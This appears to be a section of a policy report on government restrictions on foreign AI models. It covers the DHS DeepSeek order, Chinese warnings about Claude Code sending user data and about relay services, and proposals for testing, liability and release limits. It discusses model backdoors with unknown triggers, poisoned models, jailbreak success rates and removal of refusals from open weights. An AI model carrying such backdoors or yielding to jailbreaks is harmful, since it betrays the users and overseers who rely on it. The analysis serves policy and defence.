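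Governments have placed tighter restrictions on their own computers than on private business. The broadest American restriction is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order, dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order tells federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have.

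| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order | DeepSeek products, and other companies' products developed with them, at federal civilian agencies | In force; agencies can request exceptions |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems | In force |
| Bans in Virginia, Texas and New York | State-level restrictions | In force by April 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries on federal systems | Not passed as of October 2026 |
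| Proposed federal contract clause | Any AI component from outside the United States | Draft as of March 2026 |

*Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*, a blog post by the software company Splunk, describes the defence act and the draft clause. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar says his No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban beyond DeepSeek.

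The DHS order covers DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not stop an agency from using Qwen, which has far more downloads than DeepSeek. It exempts the agencies' national security systems, which fall under other rules. Because the order also extends to other companies' products, an agency that uses the Nemotron model derived from a DeepSeek model would have to work out whether the order applies, even though NVIDIA published the model and DeepSeek has no control over the agency's copy.

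Australia and Taiwan told government bodies in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek, citing security. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models, from any country, to give documentation to businesses that build on those models. This helps an honest buyer trace a model, but the Act doesn't bar governments from using a model because of where it came from.

### China's warnings about American tools

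Chinese officials have similar worries about American AI. In July 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used a vulnerability database it runs to warn of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The ministry said several versions released between April and June sent users' sensitive information to remote servers without their consent, and advised users to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a safe version.

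People's Daily Online's *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), an editorial from the state-run Global Times, cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had quietly added software in March to spy on customers in China. A developer who took the program apart found that it could send back information such as the user's location and identity markers. A member of the Claude Code team replied on social media that this was an experiment to prevent account abuse and detect possible distillation. The editorial asks why, in that case, Anthropic hid the function from users.

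Anthropic had a plausible reason to look for such users, given the distillation campaigns it alleges, but that does not resolve the complaint about secrecy. The editorial uses the incident to promote Chinese technology and accuses Western politicians of offering no solid evidence for their claims about Chinese models.

The Ministry of State Security had issued a different warning on 8 June, about relay services. These intermediaries give Chinese developers access to several models through one connection, including American models that are not officially available in mainland China. The ministry said that some relays store users' data without adequate encryption, so the data could leak or be sold (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

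Both warnings concern the software and services around a model, not hidden behaviour in its weights. The Claude Code function was part of an ordinary program, so a developer could find it by reading the code and users could remove it by upgrading. In the relay case, the danger comes from the company in the middle and would exist even if the model itself were safe.

### The main policy proposals

A Just Security essay recommends testing models before restricting them. It proposes that CAISI test important Chinese models quickly and publish the results, that its parent body, NIST, turn the tests into standards, and that the Commerce Department restrict models based on the evidence. According to the essay, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute took only days. The essay estimates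 that a robust testing programme would cost $60 million a year.

This plan's main weakness is that a test can't rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The essay lists backdoors as something testers can measure, and says that a model which met the standards "would be considered safe". Current scanners can't justify that conclusion. After seeing a published pass, a careless buyer could drop the isolation and code review that would have limited the damage from a backdoor.

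Customers may not care about disclosure. Fedasiuk supports rules requiring companies to tell customers where they process their data and where a base model was trained, but expects most price-sensitive users to carry on as before. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will ignore security to save money. Disclosure would still help a bank or hospital that wants to avoid a risk it can't currently see.

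The Commerce Department could restrict models from untrusted developers using the same powers it used in 2024 to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The department found that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that the company's software had privileged access to users' computers. China's intelligence law supports a similar argument against using a model through a Chinese company's service. The argument is weaker for downloaded weights, because they don't give the developer that kind of access.

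Fedasiuk also wants Congress to consider making websites and cloud companies that distribute models legally responsible for basic checks, such as scanning files and documenting where they came from. He argues that nobody is currently responsible when a poisoned model does harm. Liability would give hosts a reason to catch crude tampering, especially in packaged files, where most known cases are. But hosts can't reliably find a skilfully made backdoor, so courts would have to decide how much checking was enough. Fedasiuk concedes that strict rules could drive developers to foreign hosts that do no screening.

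He would go further for models that American cloud companies serve, requiring them to meet a minimum standard for resisting jailbreaks. CAISI found that R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for similar American models. Such a rule could reduce casual misuse through large hosts, but it would do little about people who download the weights, because they can remove a model's refusals even if it met the standard.

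Limits on release are meant to prevent that problem. A government could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, and to delay or withhold the weights if the result was too dangerous. Publication can't be reversed, so developers and governments lose full control of a model once its weights are out. But a law binds only the developers within its reach. An American limit would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, and a Chinese limit now would not recall the copies that people have already made. Bans on use also have limited reach. DeepSeek and Qwen models are available from dozens of sites, and a ban in one country does not delete files from private computers there, let alone abroad. Limits on release would also deprive defenders such as Hugging Face of models they can run themselves.

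The remaining proposal is to give businesses a better alternative. The House report calls for more American open-weight models, and a bill that was advancing in Congress in September would promote them while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The report notes that the best American open model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. If American models were as good and as cheap as Chinese ones, many companies would switch without a ban, including those in countries where American rules don't apply.

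Trusted developers can reduce the risk of a deliberate backdoor, though outsiders can still poison the public text their models train on. These developers can't stop people from removing their models' refusals. If the United States succeeded in publishing a much more capable open model, honest businesses would have less reason to depend on Chinese ones, but criminals anywhere could also download it and remove its refusals.
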